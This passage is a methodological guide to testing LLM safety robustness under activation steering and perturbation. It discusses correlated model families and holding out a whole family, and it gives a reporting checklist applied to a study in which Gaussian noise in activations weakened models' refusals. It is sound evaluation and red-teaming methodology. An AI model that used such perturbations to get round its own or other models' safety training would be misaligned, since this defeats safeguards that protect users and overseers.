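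The same steering procedure can have opposite effects in different models. SteerCheck applied one procedure to three models and measured how much each vector changed the correct answer's score relative to the wrong one's. This relative score rose by 0.37 in Qwen3-14B and fell by 0.13 in Gemma-3-27B, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite showed no reliable improvement. The researchers therefore report each model separately. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compared five ways of building steering vectors on three models and found that success depends on the combination of method, model and behaviour. A forecast for one method may therefore not hold for another, even on the same model.

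The prediction interval also assumes that the new model resembles the tested ones. Results from eight open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters support a forecast for a ninth such model, but not for a much larger closed one.

### Hold out a whole family

Ten models from one family aren't ten independent cases. They share training data, architecture and often a method of safety training, so a weakness in one is likely to appear in the others. If the effects in any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for clustered answers applies to models too:

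$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} \approx 1.8$$

The ten models then say about as much about other families as two unrelated models would.

Counting model families takes some care. The 12 models in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* all descend from two families, Qwen and Llama. Four are DeepSeek models, but DeepSeek made them by further training existing Qwen and Llama models. Shahani and Scheutz's seven main models come from four developers, and three are Gemma models. SteerCheck states that its results from two Qwen series are not an independent replication.

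In *Steering off Course*, Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that the results varied substantially. The original studies had used a handful of models.

To test whether a result carries over to a new model family, a tester can leave one family out while making every decision. Suppose the study covers Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models. The tester uses the first three families to choose the relative depth, the range of sizes, the recipe for the steering vector and the grader's threshold, then writes down a prediction interval for Mistral before running the Mistral models. Repeating this for each family gives four forecasts to compare with four results.

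The tester may still need to compute a new steering vector for the held-out family, because its activations can have a different number of entries. This is acceptable if the procedure stays fixed. If the tester adjusts the layer or strength after seeing the new family's scores, the method has been fitted to that family and the scores no longer test a forecast. With only four families the check is coarse, but it can show that a method works in only one of them.

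### What to put in the report

The table below lists what a reader needs to judge or repeat a perturbation test. The last column applies the list to Shahani and Scheutz's study, which documents its results better than most.

| Item | What to report | Shahani and Scheutz |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Exact release of each model | Names and sizes, but the model list gives no version for Mistral 7B |
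| Site | Layer and part of the model | Input of every layer at once |
| Tokens | Which tokens, and whether the noise changes | All tokens, with new noise in every pass |
| Relative size | ε, which activation length it uses and how the tester chose it | Missing: only σ, picked by hand for each model |
| Perturbation type | Noise, search or named direction, with its formula | Gaussian noise with mean zero |
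| Controls | Same-size perturbations, harmless requests, and the search each received | Clean runs only |
| Seeds | Number, values and what they vary | 12 seeds, all listed, varying only the noise |
| Capability check | Score on a neutral task at every size | Missing for the seven main models; maths on two others |
| Grader error | Both error rates on perturbed answers | Not measured; the researchers checked answers by hand and warn that the grader may flag incoherent text |
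| Full curves | Every size, with individual results | Six noise levels and a clean run for each main model, with every trial |
| Failed settings | All settings tried, including those without an effect | Qwen2.5's failure described in words, without noise levels or scores |
| Scope of the claim | Models, requests and sizes it covers | Describes the weakness as systemic, from one set of requests and open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters |

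Some of these gaps would be easy to fill because the models are public. Anyone can run them on ordinary prompts, record the length of the activations at each layer and convert σ into a relative size. Checking capability would require new runs at the same noise levels, and measuring the grader's error rates would require hand-labelled answers.

The missing Qwen2.5 results are harder to replace. Without knowing which noise levels Shahani and Scheutz tried, a reader can't tell whether the model kept refusing until it broke down or stopped refusing earlier, at a noise level between the ones they tested.
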